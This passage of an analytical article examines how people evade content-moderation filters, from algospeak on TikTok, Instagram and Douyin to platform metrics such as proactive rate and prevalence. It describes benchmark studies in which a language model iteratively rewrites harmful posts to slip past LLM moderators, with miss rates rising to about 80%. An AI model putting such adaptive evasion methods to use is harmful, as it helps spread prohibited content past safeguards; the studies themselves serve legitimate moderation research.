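Code words were the most effective disguise. When a statement contained four, it escaped 80% of the time. GPT-4o-mini still caught more than 80% of statements with unfamiliar misspellings at the highest level, in sharp contrast to the classifiers of 2018. An appendix to the paper gives 3.7 instead of 2.7 as the number of code words at which half the statements escaped GPT-4o-mini, but the finding does not depend on that figure, because the other six models reached that point after 1.7 to 2.7 code words.

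Code words were also among the hardest disguises to read. GPT-4o-mini could restore a statement containing just one code word only 40% of the time. Taken literally, the table implies that code words get a statement past the filter only once readers can no longer understand it.

That reading is too strong, because the models had a harder task than human readers. Someone who sees "the jab" understands it without guessing that the original word was "vaccine". Paraphrases are designed to keep the meaning, yet the test rated them as unreadable as code words, which suggests that it measured the recovery of exact words more than understanding. The models also had no prior exposure to the code words, whereas a creator's regular followers have usually seen them before. Fillies and colleagues agree that experiments with people are still needed.

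The smaller differences in the table mean little because each level of each strategy had only 20 statements, so one statement shifts a result by five percentage points. Fillies and colleagues nevertheless suggest that moderators would benefit if evaders moved from loose paraphrase to more formal codes such as abbreviations. The researchers expect such codes to be easier to detect and harder to understand. But for GPT-4o-mini, abbreviations hid half of the statements at almost the same point as paraphrases did and stayed readable much longer.

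The results across all seven models are more robust. In 42 of the 49 combinations of model and strategy, detection fell significantly as more words changed, and in 33 the models' ability to read the statements also fell significantly. Some models flagged statements that they could not decode, especially ones full of emoji. A filter may therefore be able to catch a disguised post without understanding it, because the post looks odd. All 700 variants came from false statements, so the experiment can't show how many harmless posts full of emoji such a filter would also flag.

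### Twelve rounds of revision

*EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) is a test built around adaptive evasion, whereas Fillies and colleagues fixed their variants in advance. The team, most of it at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, started with 5,002 real posts from Chinese shopping, social media and local-service platforms. Each post had evaded the platform's moderation until a user reported it. Professional moderators recorded what each post meant and how its author had disguised it.

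The researchers sorted the posts into 229 clusters with similar meanings and disguises, each containing between 5 and 25 posts. They then ran the following loop on every cluster:

1. A language model rewrites all the posts in the cluster according to one shared set of instructions.
2. An LLM moderator decides whether to block or pass each rewrite and gives a short reason.
3. A language model compares each rewrite with the original and scores how recognizable the harmful meaning still is.
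4. A language model studies the failures and proposes better instructions, which replace the old ones only if the cluster's overall score improves.

Jian and colleagues tested thirteen moderators, seven of which were leading large models. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp played every role except the moderator's. After twelve rounds, a rewrite counted as a success if it passed the moderator and scored at least half the maximum for recognizable meaning. The table gives the share of posts that each of the seven large models missed.

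| Moderator | Original posts | After twelve rounds | Abuse only | Pornography only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% | 46.8% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% | 57.4% | 85.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% | 48.3% | 94.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% | 62.2% | 93.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% | 73.1% | 94.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% | 71.1% | 96.7% |
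| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% | 78.6% | 98.5% |
| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% | 62.5% | 91.7% |

The last two columns also refer to the posts after twelve rounds. Gambling and fraud, at 89.8%, came close to pornography, while spam (78.0%) and advertisements that lure people off the platform (82.2%) fell in between. Abuse may be harder to disguise because the target has to understand the insult, whereas an advertiser needs only some readers to work out the message.

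Most of the increase came in the early rounds. In two clusters, one promoting gambling sites and the other luring people away through social media contacts, the seven moderators had caught every original post. After the revisions, they missed 86% and 94%, respectively. A filter's record against old evasion tactics can therefore be a very poor predictor of how well it will work once people adapt their posts to evade it.

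The other six moderators were small open-weight models. Three were in their original form, and Jian and colleagues had fine-tuned the other three, or trained them further, on 5,000 real posts from a moderation platform, half of them harmful. In the test, the small models missed 91.2% on average, and fine-tuning hardly changed that. One model's miss rate fell from 92.2% to 89.1%, while the other two models got slightly worse.

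This result differs from that of Gröndahl and colleagues, whose retrained classifiers recovered most of what they had lost, but the two teams let different sides adapt last. Gröndahl and colleagues retrained on the same alterations they then tested. Jian and colleagues trained on past posts, then gave the attacker twelve more rounds, and did not retrain a moderator on the successful rewrites, which a platform would want to do next.

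### What the 80% figure depends on

All 5,002 posts had already evaded one moderation system, so even the leading models' initial miss rate of 38.4% does not measure their recall on ordinary violations. On average, the models caught 62% of these posts, which a platform's own checks had let through. That might be a large improvement for a platform still using older classifiers, provided that the models did not also flag many harmless posts.

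The test let the attacker fail any number of times. A cluster holds 22 posts on average, so twelve rounds mean more than 260 submissions of forbidden material. A real platform would probably suspend an account that did this. Hosseini and colleagues had already proposed in 2017 that services temporarily block anyone who fails a toxicity check several times. The attacker also received the moderator's written reasons, which are far more informative than a removal notice or an unexplained drop in views. Facebook, by contrast, hid from suspected phishers that it had blocked anything.

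Evaders can avoid such penalties by opening new accounts, or by practicing on a different model and posting only what works. To test the second approach, Jian and colleagues took rewrites developed against one of three moderators (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and submitted them unchanged to the other two. Between 49% and 55% still succeeded, compared with 72% to 77% against the original target.

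The result also depends on which model does the rewriting. With Gemini as the moderator, DeepSeek's rewrites succeeded 73.0% of the time. When Jian and colleagues gave the attacker's roles to Qwen3-32B, a smaller open-weight model, the figure was 39.9%, barely above the 37.1% of original posts that Gemini had missed without any rewriting. With GPT-5.5 it was 12.3%, mainly because that model refused or produced harmless text. The 80.3% average therefore applies only to rewrites by DeepSeek, which was both capable and compliant. The test included no human attackers, and people who know a community's slang might do better or worse than DeepSeek.

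The scores may overstate how well real readers would understand the rewrites, because the model that judged them was also given the original post. Someone scrolling through a feed has only the rewrite, which can be baffling without the original. Fillies and colleagues gave their model readers no such help, and those readers lost the meaning of code words very quickly.

Jian and colleagues had human annotators check a sample of rewrites. The annotators agreed that the harmful meaning survived in 84% of the rewrites that the scoring model counted as successes. They also found it in 77% of those that had passed the moderator but that the scoring model had rejected as unrecognizable. The researchers therefore treat their success rate as a conservative estimate. That would hold for readers who already know roughly what a post is about, such as customers looking for a seller. It is doubtful for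 strangers, because the annotators judged whether each rewrite kept the original's meaning, which assumes knowledge of the original.

The instructions to the moderators also matter. Jian and colleagues told each one to block only on clear evidence and to let doubtful posts through, so that ordinary users would not suffer. They argue that this leniency cannot account for the rise from 38% to 80%, because the instructions were the same before and after the rewriting. But disguising a post makes the evidence against it doubtful, so the leniency helps disguised posts most. Stricter instructions might have reduced both the starting level and the rise.

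They would also have blocked more harmless posts, but EvoHarmBench can't measure how many because it contains none. A moderator that blocked everything would get a perfect score on it. HateCheck does include harmless texts, and its results show that counting only misses can be misleading. Perspective caught 89.5% of the hateful texts, the most of the four classifiers tested, but wrongly flagged 52% of the harmless ones. SiftNinja, a commercial rival, wrongly flagged only 13% but caught just 9% of the hateful texts. Röttger and colleagues deliberately made the harmless texts confusing, so both classifiers would probably flag a much smaller share of ordinary posts.

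## What users write to avoid filters, and why

Outside the laboratory, people who disguise their posts have to guess what a filter blocks, so their posts reflect their beliefs about the rules as well as the rules themselves.

### Respelled hashtags on Instagram

In February 2012, a widely read *Huffington Post* article exposed Tumblr blogs that glorified thinness. By May, Tumblr, Instagram and Pinterest had announced measures against posts promoting eating disorders, as Gerrard recounts in *Beyond the hashtag* (2018). Instagram blocked searches for some hashtags and showed a warning before the results for others.

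In *Instagram Content Moderation and Lexical Variation in Pro-Eating Disorder Communities* (2016), Chancellor, Pater and colleagues collected 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 and examined 17 tags that Instagram had moderated. They found 672 lexical variants of these tags, about 40 per tag, and the spellings grew more complex over time. They concluded that the moderation had been mostly ineffective.

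| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Use of banned tags | Down 52% on average |
| Posts with variants, compared with the original tags | 70% fewer on average |
| Tags whose variants outgrew the original | 4 of 17 |
| Likes on posts with variants | 30% more |
| Self-harm content in posts with variants | More than with the original tags |

The last two rows support that verdict better than the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tag falls from 1,000 posts a month to 480 after a ban, while its variants grow from zero to 300. Of the 520 lost posts, the ban has displaced 300 (58%) to variants and prevented the rest. The ban would have no net benefit only if a post with a variant did about 1.7 times as much harm as a post with the original tag.

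The posts with variants may have been more harmful, but a higher average doesn't show that the ban made people more extreme. A ban might push people toward more extreme material, or it might put off the least committed members, leaving a group that is more extreme on average. Suppose that 20% of posts with the original tag mention self-harm, before and after the ban, and that 30% of posts with variants do. Suppose also that the total number of posts mentioning self-harm falls from 200 to 186 a month. The variants would look much worse even though there were fewer such posts overall. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to follow the same people from before the ban until after it.

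The data are also incomplete, because Instagram's data interface, through which outside software could request posts, returned nothing for banned tags. The researchers could find posts with a banned tag only in some other way, such as through a permitted tag on the same post. If people who kept using a banned tag stopped adding permitted ones, the true fall was smaller than 52%.

Some of the 672 variants were ordinary words or words in foreign languages, so posts by people who had never heard of the ban could count as evasion. This would make evasion look more common than it was. It would probably also make the variants look milder, because most of those people would not have been writing about self-harm.

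The ban was also weak, because it blocked searches but deleted no posts. People who kept using a banned tag lost little besides an audience of strangers. Use of the tags still fell by half, which suggests that reaching strangers mattered to many of the people using them. The result is weaker evidence of how people would respond to a classifier that removes posts, which would give everyone a stronger reason to disguise them.

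The pessimistic reading has nevertheless lasted. *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation* (Zhao, 2026) cites the Instagram study as showing that communities that adopted variants "grew even stronger", which describes the response to each post better than the number of posts.

### Posts without hashtags

Researchers who count hashtags will miss users who leave them out. To find such users, Gerrard opened new accounts on Instagram and Tumblr. Instagram blocked searches for certain tags but not for users, and by searching for users Gerrard found 96 accounts related to eating disorders, 74 of them public. Tumblr let Gerrard follow topics as if they were blogs, and Gerrard chose 50 of the accounts it then recommended.

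| Platform | Accounts | Posts examined | Posts with hashtags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 74 | 1,612 | 561 (35%) |
| Tumblr | 50 | 1,000 | 218 (22%) |
| Both | 124 | 2,612 | 779 (30%) |

A study that collected posts by hashtag would have missed 70% of these. Gerrard takes the low use of hashtags as evidence that members no longer trusted hashtags to keep them safe.

The difference between the platforms casts some doubt on that explanation. Tumblr blocked no searches and only displayed a supportive message that users could scroll past, yet its users added hashtags less often than Instagram's did. If search blocks were the main reason for leaving out hashtags, Instagram's users should have left them out more often. Tumblr's rules forbade blogs that promoted eating disorders, so its users had some reason to be discreet. But many people never bother with hashtags, and Gerrard gives no figure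 for ordinary accounts or for the same community before 2012.

Members also recognized one another by other signals, such as abbreviations in their profiles and a shared style of picture. Several of these also appear on ordinary fitness accounts. Gerrard needed a long time to learn the difference, and a paid reviewer has only a few seconds per post. Many profiles had a disclaimer that the owner was not promoting anything, and some people announced a backup account in case the platform closed their main one. Gerrard reads the disclaimers partly as messages to moderators, although people may also have written them to escape stigma. Some could be sincere, since posts about recovery often appear alongside the others.

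The platforms' own recommendations also helped such posts circulate, so content can survive a hashtag ban even if nobody tries to evade it. Gerrard posted nothing and followed no users, but Instagram began suggesting similar material after Gerrard saved some posts, and Pinterest emailed recommendations almost daily. When Gerrard followed an eating disorder as a topic on Tumblr, an automatic message offered "all the best things" about it, directly below the supportive message.

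Gerrard concludes that search blocks seem designed to protect curious newcomers, because people already in the community rarely need to search. If so, counting how many newcomers find the community would test the blocks better than counting what members still post. Neither Gerrard nor Chancellor and colleagues measured how many newcomers did.

### Altered captions in Chinese film recaps

Zhao measured evasion in Chinese film recaps, videos in which a narrator retells a movie over clips from it. The captions are embedded in the video image, and creators often alter a word there but say it normally in the narration. Zhao downloaded 200,913 recaps from 96 YouTube channels that had each posted at least 1,000 videos. At least 73 of the channels also existed on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, usually with far more followers, so the creators probably wrote their captions with Douyin's rules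 in mind.

To find the altered words, Zhao went through these steps:

1. Software read the captions from the video images.
2. GPT-4o, which Zhao had fine-tuned on examples, looked for Latin letters in place of Chinese characters and guessed the original word. For example, "gwy" stands for *gongwuyuan*, a civil servant.
3. Zhao checked the guesses, going back to the full caption or the video where the meaning was unclear, and kept only those that held up.

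This produced a dictionary of 2,067 altered terms. Zhao then counted how often each word appeared in altered and in plain form across all the captions.

The count is a lower bound because it covers only one kind of disguise. Creators also split words, leave them out of the caption, or use emoji and nicknames such as "Uncle Hat" for the police. Zhao found no reliable way to detect these, and some abbreviations were too short to decode with confidence. Zhao chose to miss such cases rather than add wrong guesses to the dictionary.

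About 80% of the channels altered words, but only 15% of the videos contained an altered word. Zhao's counts by topic add up to about 3.3 million uses of the words in this dictionary, of which 89,765 (2.7%) were altered. Most creators therefore disguise some words, but they usually write even these words plainly. The table shows some of the topics.

| Topic | Altered uses | Share of all uses |
|---|---|---|
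| Killing | 20,802 | 5.5% |
| Poison and drugs | 4,693 | 4.2% |
| Weapons | 6,022 | 3.5% |
| Death | 18,097 | 3.2% |
| Police | 8,391 | 3.2% |
| Sex | 1,586 | 2.6% |
| Superlatives and similar words ("most", "first") | 10,082 | 1.8% |
| Money | 2,677 | 1.1% |

If Douyin reliably punished these words, creators probably wouldn't leave so many of them unaltered. Douyin might still punish them in certain contexts, or only some of the time. We can't tell from the YouTube copies what happened to the same videos on Douyin.

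Words such as "first" and "most" are inoffensive, but Chinese advertising law forbids absolute claims like "the best", and the authorities have penalized many online merchants for making them. Film recaps are not advertisements, however, and Douyin's vice president Liang Li has said that the platform restricts such language only in e-commerce. He also dismissed as rumors the lists of supposedly sensitive words that circulate among creators and the belief that they must write *mi* instead of "money". Douyin's officials say the platform can recognize forbidden words in altered form. If all of this is true, many of these disguises are useless, because the words are either permitted anyway or recognized despite the disguise.

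Creators can check their scripts with commercial tools whose makers claim they can identify risky words. Zhao put the original words back into a 5% sample of the captions and ran two of these tools, Cizhua and Check51, on the result. The sample contained 171 words that creators had altered, and the tools together flagged 61 of them, or 36%. Cizhua also raised 947 flags, and Check51 raised 3,116, for words that the creators had left alone. The creators and the tools can't both be right about what Douyin blocks. Zhao points out that the tools' makers have a reason to exaggerate, since a tool that finds many dangers looks useful.

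Zhao argues that users alter words because of what they believe about moderation, regardless of what the platform does. The evidence that these beliefs are mistaken is good for "first" and "most", because a known law covers a different kind of speech. The evidence is weaker for words about killing or drugs. Zhao interviewed no creators and had no access to Douyin's filter, so the claim that these words are safe rests largely on statements by a company that wants people to stop altering them.

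Zhao also tested whether people with more to lose are more careful. Creators altered words less often in recaps that contained a paid advertisement, by about 1.3 percentage points after accounting for caption length and audience size, although Zhao had expected them to alter more. For words about the police, the rate was 1.3%, compared with 3.3% in their other videos from the same days. But they altered superlatives more often, in 3.0% of uses compared with 2.2%. So when the advertising law plausibly did apply, creators took more care with the words it covers. Zhao could not explain why they altered the other words less often, and only 498 videos contained an advertisement.

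The dictionary contains almost no political names and little about LGBTQ people. Zhao suspects that creators avoid these subjects altogether because the penalties could be severe. If so, respelling is most common where people think the risk is moderate, and disguised words may be rarest where moderation is strictest.

### Creators' own reasons

Klug and colleagues interviewed 19 TikTok creators in the United States, Britain and Canada who had between 14,000 and 554,000 followers. Most had received at least one violation notice, for such things as harassment, dangerous acts or nudity. TikTok had removed their videos, temporarily stopped them from uploading or banned their accounts. All of them thought the videos in question were harmless.

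Creators complain mostly that moderation ignores context. One who discussed murders in novels used a substitute for the word "murder" for fear of a notice about dangerous acts. A gay creator who reclaimed an anti-gay slur had the videos removed for hate speech. Another creator, who taught viewers about sexual assault, had a video containing the word "harassment" removed under the rule against harassment, but found that such content stayed up when the word was disguised.

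These complaints come from the creators, and TikTok might describe the same videos differently. The complaints are believable, though, because in laboratory tests Perspective often flagged texts that quoted hate speech to condemn it. TikTok uses its own systems, but any classifier that relies too heavily on keywords would make the same mistake.

It is harder to know whether respelling helps. One interviewed creator thought algospeak worked about 90% of the time, but if 90% of plainly worded videos also stay up, respelling makes no difference. Creators rarely post the same video in both forms, so each success seems to confirm that respelling works. A failure does too, since the creator can conclude that TikTok now detects that spelling and a new one is needed. Several creators had moved from respellings to emoji and gestures for this reason.

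The creators could learn even less from views than from removals, and they disagreed about whether TikTok secretly hid videos at all. One who doubted it called algospeak a "hyper-paranoid kind of language".

TikTok publishes no list of banned words, so creators have to guess and sometimes censor themselves needlessly, according to PBS's *Is Social Media Censorship Unaliving Language?*. *Among the New Words*, a column in the journal *American Speech*, describes people avoiding any mention of violence, race, mental health or politics "just in case". Losing a video or an account can hurt a creator far more than avoiding one harmless word, so even someone who thinks a rumor that a word is banned is probably false may follow it.

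In *They Edited Out her Nip Nops*, Calhoun and Fawcett (2023) found that TikTok creators most often alter words about contested subjects such as race, gender and sexuality. People of all backgrounds did this, but those who expressed the most fear of suppression came mainly from marginalized groups, as Calhoun explained in Illinois News Bureau's *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed*. That fear is evidence of an uneven burden, but it can't show how often TikTok suppresses each group, and Calhoun noted that there are no public statistics on TikTok's moderation.

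Algospeak also causes problems when it gets past moderation. One creator complained of spending more time dodging TikTok's "little community guidelines bot" than making helpful videos. A teenager who searches for plain medical terms may not find a sex educator who has disguised those terms. Klug and colleagues report that some audiences found the substitutes funny, but for several creators the humor did not make up for having to use them.

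### From evasion to slang

Some people write "unalive" even when they aren't worried about a filter. Calhoun and Fawcett compare algospeak to an avoidance register, a way of speaking that people adopt to avoid saying certain words. On TikTok, where users constantly copy and vary one another's jokes, the practice spread to posts that were unlikely to be removed. In those posts, it became a form of play, a comment on censorship or a sign of political allegiance.

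Creators first wrote "le$bean" for "lesbian" to get past a filter, and TikTok's text-to-speech feature read this aloud as "le dollar bean". A lesbian couple used the result in a popular video, and other women adopted it as a name for themselves, so they had a reason to say it besides avoiding a filter. According to Illinois News Bureau, people also replaced the word "white" with pictures of teeth or toilet paper, or wrote "blank google doc". These jokes partly mock the idea that a platform would object to the word.

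NPR's *From gr\*pists to nip nops, how self-censorship shapes the language of TikTok* (2025) likewise describes algospeak as a game for some people and, for others, crucial to sharing their experiences. Both groups may use the same word. The table separates the main reasons people alter words.

| Reason for the altered wording | Example | Would the plain version break a rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a wrongful removal | A sex educator who writes "seggs" | Usually not |
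| Obeying a rumored restriction | A film narrator who disguises "first" | No |
| Joking or showing membership | "Le dollar bean" | No |
| Spreading prohibited content | A post promoting eating disorders under a respelled tag | Yes |

Because of this mixture, the amount of algospeak on a platform is a poor measure of how much prohibited content escapes its filters. Without any change in the filters' recall, algospeak could become more common because moderation became stricter, a rumor spread or a joke caught on, or less common because people stopped worrying or stopped discussing the subject.

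### When rule-breakers use the same words

Vaccine opponents have used many of the same methods as sex educators. Rachel Moran and Joseph Schafer, who were part of a University of Washington team that studied how vaccine opponents got around moderation on Facebook and Instagram, described respelling and coded language in an interview with Community Signal, a podcast for people who run online communities. Carter (2022), in *Why are anti-vaccine influencers on Instagram using the "Let's Get Vaccinated" stickers?*, reports that some opponents also added Instagram's own pro-vaccine stickers to their posts, and that some of them claimed this helped them avoid moderation. That claim is a guess about a hidden system, like the film narrators' guesses about "first".

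Both these influencers and the sex educators may sincerely believe that the platform is silencing them unfairly, so the difference between them is what they post. The influencers can also profit from that belief. *Alt-health influencers and the threat of social media deplatforming* (2024) finds that the threat of removal reduces harmful health content on the platform making the threat. But influencers also use the threat to build an audience, which they then direct to fringe sites. *Memes Save Lives* (Baker and Walsh, 2024) describes makers of anti-vaccination memes who adapt them to each platform and send viewers on to less regulated ones. A mild post that passes the filter may therefore lead viewers to content that the filter would have blocked.

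People who respell words to avoid wrongful removal make it easier for others to hide. Suppose 1,000 posts a day use a substitute word to sell something forbidden, and no other posts use it. Once the platform learns the word, it can delete every post containing that word without making a mistake. Then ordinary creators, afraid that the plain word will get their posts removed, adopt the substitute and write another 19,000 posts a day with it. The same rule now wrongly removes 19,000 posts a day and correctly removes 1,000, a precision of 5%.

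Dalvi and colleagues' improved spam filter could treat camouflage as evidence of spam because, in their model, only spammers used it. Camouflage is much weaker evidence on TikTok. A platform that treats respelling as suspicious would punish people who learned to respell because of its earlier mistakes, and give them a reason to invent another spelling.

Ordinary creators also teach other people coded words. Once popular videos have made a word familiar, someone can use it in a prohibited message and nearly all readers will understand. "Accountant" was used to mean "sex worker" before TikTok existed, but according to Calhoun, its use there helped it spread to new communities. A filter now has to distinguish between sex workers, people joking about their jobs and actual accountants.

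Far-right users have a similar advantage because the emoji and numbers that VOX-Pol found in TikTok comments in 2025 have innocent uses. A rule against these symbols would catch many people who had never heard of the code, so the filter has to rely on the surrounding words, the account's history or its connections to other accounts.

No one knows how often rule-breakers use ordinary algospeak. Zhao did not sort the captions into permitted and prohibited speech. Klug and colleagues excluded videos that showed graphic nudity, violence or extremism when recruiting, so they were unlikely to interview people who use algospeak to break the rules. Their finding that algospeak mostly protects harmless posts is therefore partly a result of whom they interviewed. The studies of eating-disorder communities and vaccine opponents have the opposite bias because the researchers looked for harmful content.

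A filter that judged meaning well would leave the educator's video up whether or not it contained the plain word, and would catch a prohibited message in either spelling. But creators would stop disguising their words only if they knew the filter had improved, and Douyin's experience suggests that telling them is not enough. The company has published guidance on which terms its merchants may use, and its officials have repeatedly denied the rumors, but film narrators went on altering permitted words.

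Zhao recommends more transparency and fewer unexplained filtering mistakes. For example, a platform could tell creators whether it had restricted a video and under which rule. That would correct a false belief more convincingly than a general denial, because creators could compare the notice with their falling view count. However, the notices would also show determined evaders which attempts had failed.

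## What platforms' own figures show

Creators see only what happens to their own posts, but platforms have a record of everything their filters removed and can also take random samples of what people viewed. Platforms publish figures from both sources, and the same filter can look excellent by one and poor by the other.

### The proactive rate

A platform's proactive rate is the share of the content it removed that it found before any user reported it. Suppose users publish 100,000 posts that break a rule against hate speech, and the platform removes 5,000 of them, of which its classifiers found 4,850 and users reported 150. The platform can truthfully report a proactive rate of 97%. That rate leaves out the 95,000 posts that are still up. The classifiers' recall, the share of all the rule-breaking posts that they found, is below 5%.

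The proactive rate can rise while the platform removes less. If a clumsier reporting form cuts the removals that begin with a user's report from 150 to 50, the proactive rate rises to 99%. According to *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Fox Business, Facebook cut the time reviewers spent on hate speech complaints in 2019 and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints, which made its AI look more successful in the public statistics.

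In *Meta in Myanmar, Part III*, Kissane collects news stories in which journalists mistook Facebook's rate to mean that the company caught about 95% of all hate speech. Companies sometimes word their figures in ways that encourage this mistake. YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* puts automated detection at "94% of all violative content on YouTube", which is almost certainly a proactive rate. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*, a log of corrections to YouTube's statistics, gives the equivalent figure for the end of 2017 as a share of removed videos. Automated flagging found 6.7 million of the 8.3 million videos removed, or 81%.

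### The Facebook documents of 2021

The worked example is close to what Facebook's employees believed about their own filters. Frances Haugen, a product manager, left the company in 2021 with tens of thousands of internal documents, and her lawyers filed complaints with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint* and Kissane quote several of the employees' estimates.

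| Content | Estimated share that Facebook acted on |
|---|---|
| Hate speech, 2019 memo | About 2% |
| Hate speech, 2021 memo | 3–5% |
| Violence and incitement, 2021 memo | About 0.6% |
| Hate speech in Afghanistan | 0.23% |

In the 2019 memo, a senior engineer doubted that Facebook could get beyond 10–20% in the short to medium term without a major change in strategy. According to the 2021 memo, the method itself was at fault, and training a classifier on 100,000 labeled posts and letting it delete at 95% precision would never "make much of a dent". Nearly all posts that fell below the strict threshold for automatic deletion stayed up.

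These are rough estimates, and accounts of them differ on whether they count posts or views. Kissane also points out that the public has only excerpts, chosen because they contradict Facebook's statements, and that dissenting views inside the company are presumably missing. The estimates cover deletion but not demotion, and they don't show that evasion caused the misses. According to one document, Facebook had no Hindi or Bengali classifiers, so people writing hate speech in those languages had no classifier to evade.

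### Counting views instead of removals

In *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, Guy Rosen (2021), the company's vice president of integrity, conceded that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing". He wanted people to judge Facebook instead by prevalence, the share of views that hate speech accounted for, which was 0.05%, or 5 in every 10,000.

Facebook (2019) compares prevalence to the concentration of a pollutant in the air. To estimate prevalence, reviewers label a sample of views, so a post seen by a million people is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post seen by one. The sample includes posts that no classifier or user flagged, which is the main advantage of this measure over the proactive rate.

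Because violations are rare, platforms need large samples to measure how often they are viewed. At 5 violations per 10,000 views, a platform would have to label about 770,000 randomly chosen views to estimate the rate to within 0.5 per 10,000 with 95% confidence. Meta's *Prevalence* describes stratified sampling, which needs fewer labels because it takes more views from places where violations are common. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues use a model's risk scores to choose views for a daily sample, then label them with a language model that handles both pictures and text.

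For the estimate to be right on average, each sampled view has to count for all the views it represents. Suppose the platform samples one in 1,000 risky-looking views and one in 100,000 of the rest. Each violation it finds then counts as 1,000 views in the first group and 100,000 in the second. Well-disguised posts are likely to be in the second group, where finding one more or one fewer violation changes the estimate a lot. For the rarest violations, Meta publishes only an upper limit.

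Rosen's figure and the leaked estimates can both be correct. If deletion had prevented only 5% of hate speech views, prevalence without it would have been about 5.3 per 10,000 views instead of 5. Prevalence is low mainly because people spend most of their time looking at other things, so it is a poor measure of how well the filter works.

The trend is more informative. Facebook's first published figure, for the third quarter of 2020, was 10 to 11 views of hate speech per 10,000 content views, according to the Reuters report in Slashdot's *Facebook Estimates Hate Speech Seen In 1 Out of 1,000 Views*. The rate had halved by mid-2021, and Rosen credited much of the fall to better and more widely used AI. If the employees were right that deletion still reached only 3–5% of hate speech, most of the fall must have come from something other than deletion. Demotion is a plausible cause, since Facebook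 uses it when its classifiers rate a post as a likely but not certain violation. A filter too inaccurate to be used for deleting posts may therefore still reduce how many people see them.

### Gmail and YouTube

Gmail provides one of the clearest published examples of a filter recovering effectiveness against evasion. Before a spam classifier can score a message, a text vectorizer has to turn the text into numbers. Spammers try to confuse the vectorizer with look-alike letters, invisible characters and stuffed keywords. In 2023 Google described a replacement, RETVec, which computes the numbers from the characters in each word. Engineers trained it on deliberately altered text.

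Replacing the previous vectorizer in Gmail's spam classifier with RETVec raised the spam detection rate by 38% and cut the false-positive rate by 19.4%. A lower threshold can't explain this result, because it would have raised both rates. The classifier had become better at telling spam from ordinary mail.

Google gives no absolute rates. If the 38% is a proportional increase, the old classifier caught at most about 72% of the spam in the comparison, because 1.38 times anything higher would exceed 100%. If it means percentage points, the ceiling is 62%. Either way, the old classifier missed more than a quarter of that spam, although Gmail's other defenses may have stopped some of what it missed. Google had used RETVec internally for about a year by then, long enough for spammers to have started adapting but too short to show how long the gain would last.

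YouTube's equivalent of prevalence is the violative view rate, the percentage of views that go to videos breaking its rules. The rate excludes spam, according to Google's *Transparency Report*. In the fourth quarter of 2020 it was 0.16–0.18%, more than 70% below its level in the same quarter of 2017, when YouTube began tracking it. That implies a 2017 rate near 0.6%. YouTube attributes the fall largely to machine learning.

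The rate was steady over the last six quarters of those three years, according to Daily Sabah's *YouTube reveals prevalence of videos violating content policy rules*. This is consistent with filters that keep pace with evaders, but it could also mean that fewer people were trying. The rate also depends on the rules. It rose slightly when YouTube tightened its policy on online gambling in early 2025, because more videos then counted as violations. When YouTube introduced the metric, NZ Herald pointed out that the rate could fall if the company judged fewer videos to be violations, and that no independent auditor checked the data.

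### Copies of the Christchurch video

Facebook's 80% block rate for copies of the 2019 Christchurch video, like a proactive rate, leaves out any copies that Facebook didn't find. *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019) gives the total of 1.5 million as the number of copies Facebook removed in those 24 hours. Counting any copies it missed would lower the rate, so the true share blocked at upload was at most 80%.

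*A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (Rosen, 2019) explains why some copies of the attack video got past Facebook's matching system. A core group kept uploading versions edited to defeat it. Many other people got past it by accident when they filmed a television with a phone, recorded their computer screen or cut the video into a new format. Some of them were sharing the video to condemn the attack. Facebook had dealt better with official propaganda from groups such as ISIS. News broadcasters and the public don't copy and re-edit that material on the same scale.

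Facebook responded by matching videos by their soundtracks, because a recording of a screen can look very different from the original and still have the same audio. Here again, a defender turned to a feature that evaders had not yet changed. An uploader can replace the soundtrack too, but someone who just films a television is unlikely to.

Facebook's classifiers did not detect the original broadcast. Rosen says they would have needed large numbers of similar videos to learn from, but such attacks are rare. Harmless livestreams of violent video games are common and look much the same, and flagging thousands of them could have buried the real attack in the reviewers' queue.

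### Reading text inside images

Facebook's *Rosetta* (2018) describes the system that Facebook built to read the text inside images, which text filters would otherwise miss. By then it was extracting text from more than a billion public images and video frames a day on Facebook and Instagram:

1. A simple classifier estimates whether an image contains any text, and the system skips the image if the probability is low.
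2. A detection model draws a box around each region that seems to contain a word.
3. A recognition model turns each box into a string of characters.
4. Other classifiers use the text to look for violations such as hate speech.

Other teams at Facebook also used the text to improve photo search, and it could help screen readers describe images to blind users. These uses helped justify the computing cost, which moderation alone might not have justified. Similar software has since become common enough for Zhao to use it on film recaps.

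Once moderation systems could read text in images, putting words in a picture no longer hid them automatically, but evaders had more steps to attack. As a hypothetical example, a system that notices 95% of the text in violating images, reads 90% of that correctly and recognizes 90% of the violations it has read would catch 77% overall. Rotating or warping the letters makes the reading less accurate, and algospeak makes the classifier less accurate even when the text is read perfectly.

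Facebook reported that spammers and others kept changing how they used text in images. Its engineers responded partly by generating artificial training images, with text in varied shapes and at varied angles, because people could not label real images fast enough. Video remained harder because reading every frame would have wasted a lot of computing power.

### Meta's retreat from automatic removal

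Meta announced in January 2025 that it would raise its removal thresholds and rely more on users' reports, as part of a wider reduction in moderation. While it worked on automated systems that were making too many mistakes, it turned them off, but it kept looking proactively for illegal and severe violations. Meta had estimated that one or two of every 10 removals in December 2024 were wrong, when it was removing millions of posts a day.

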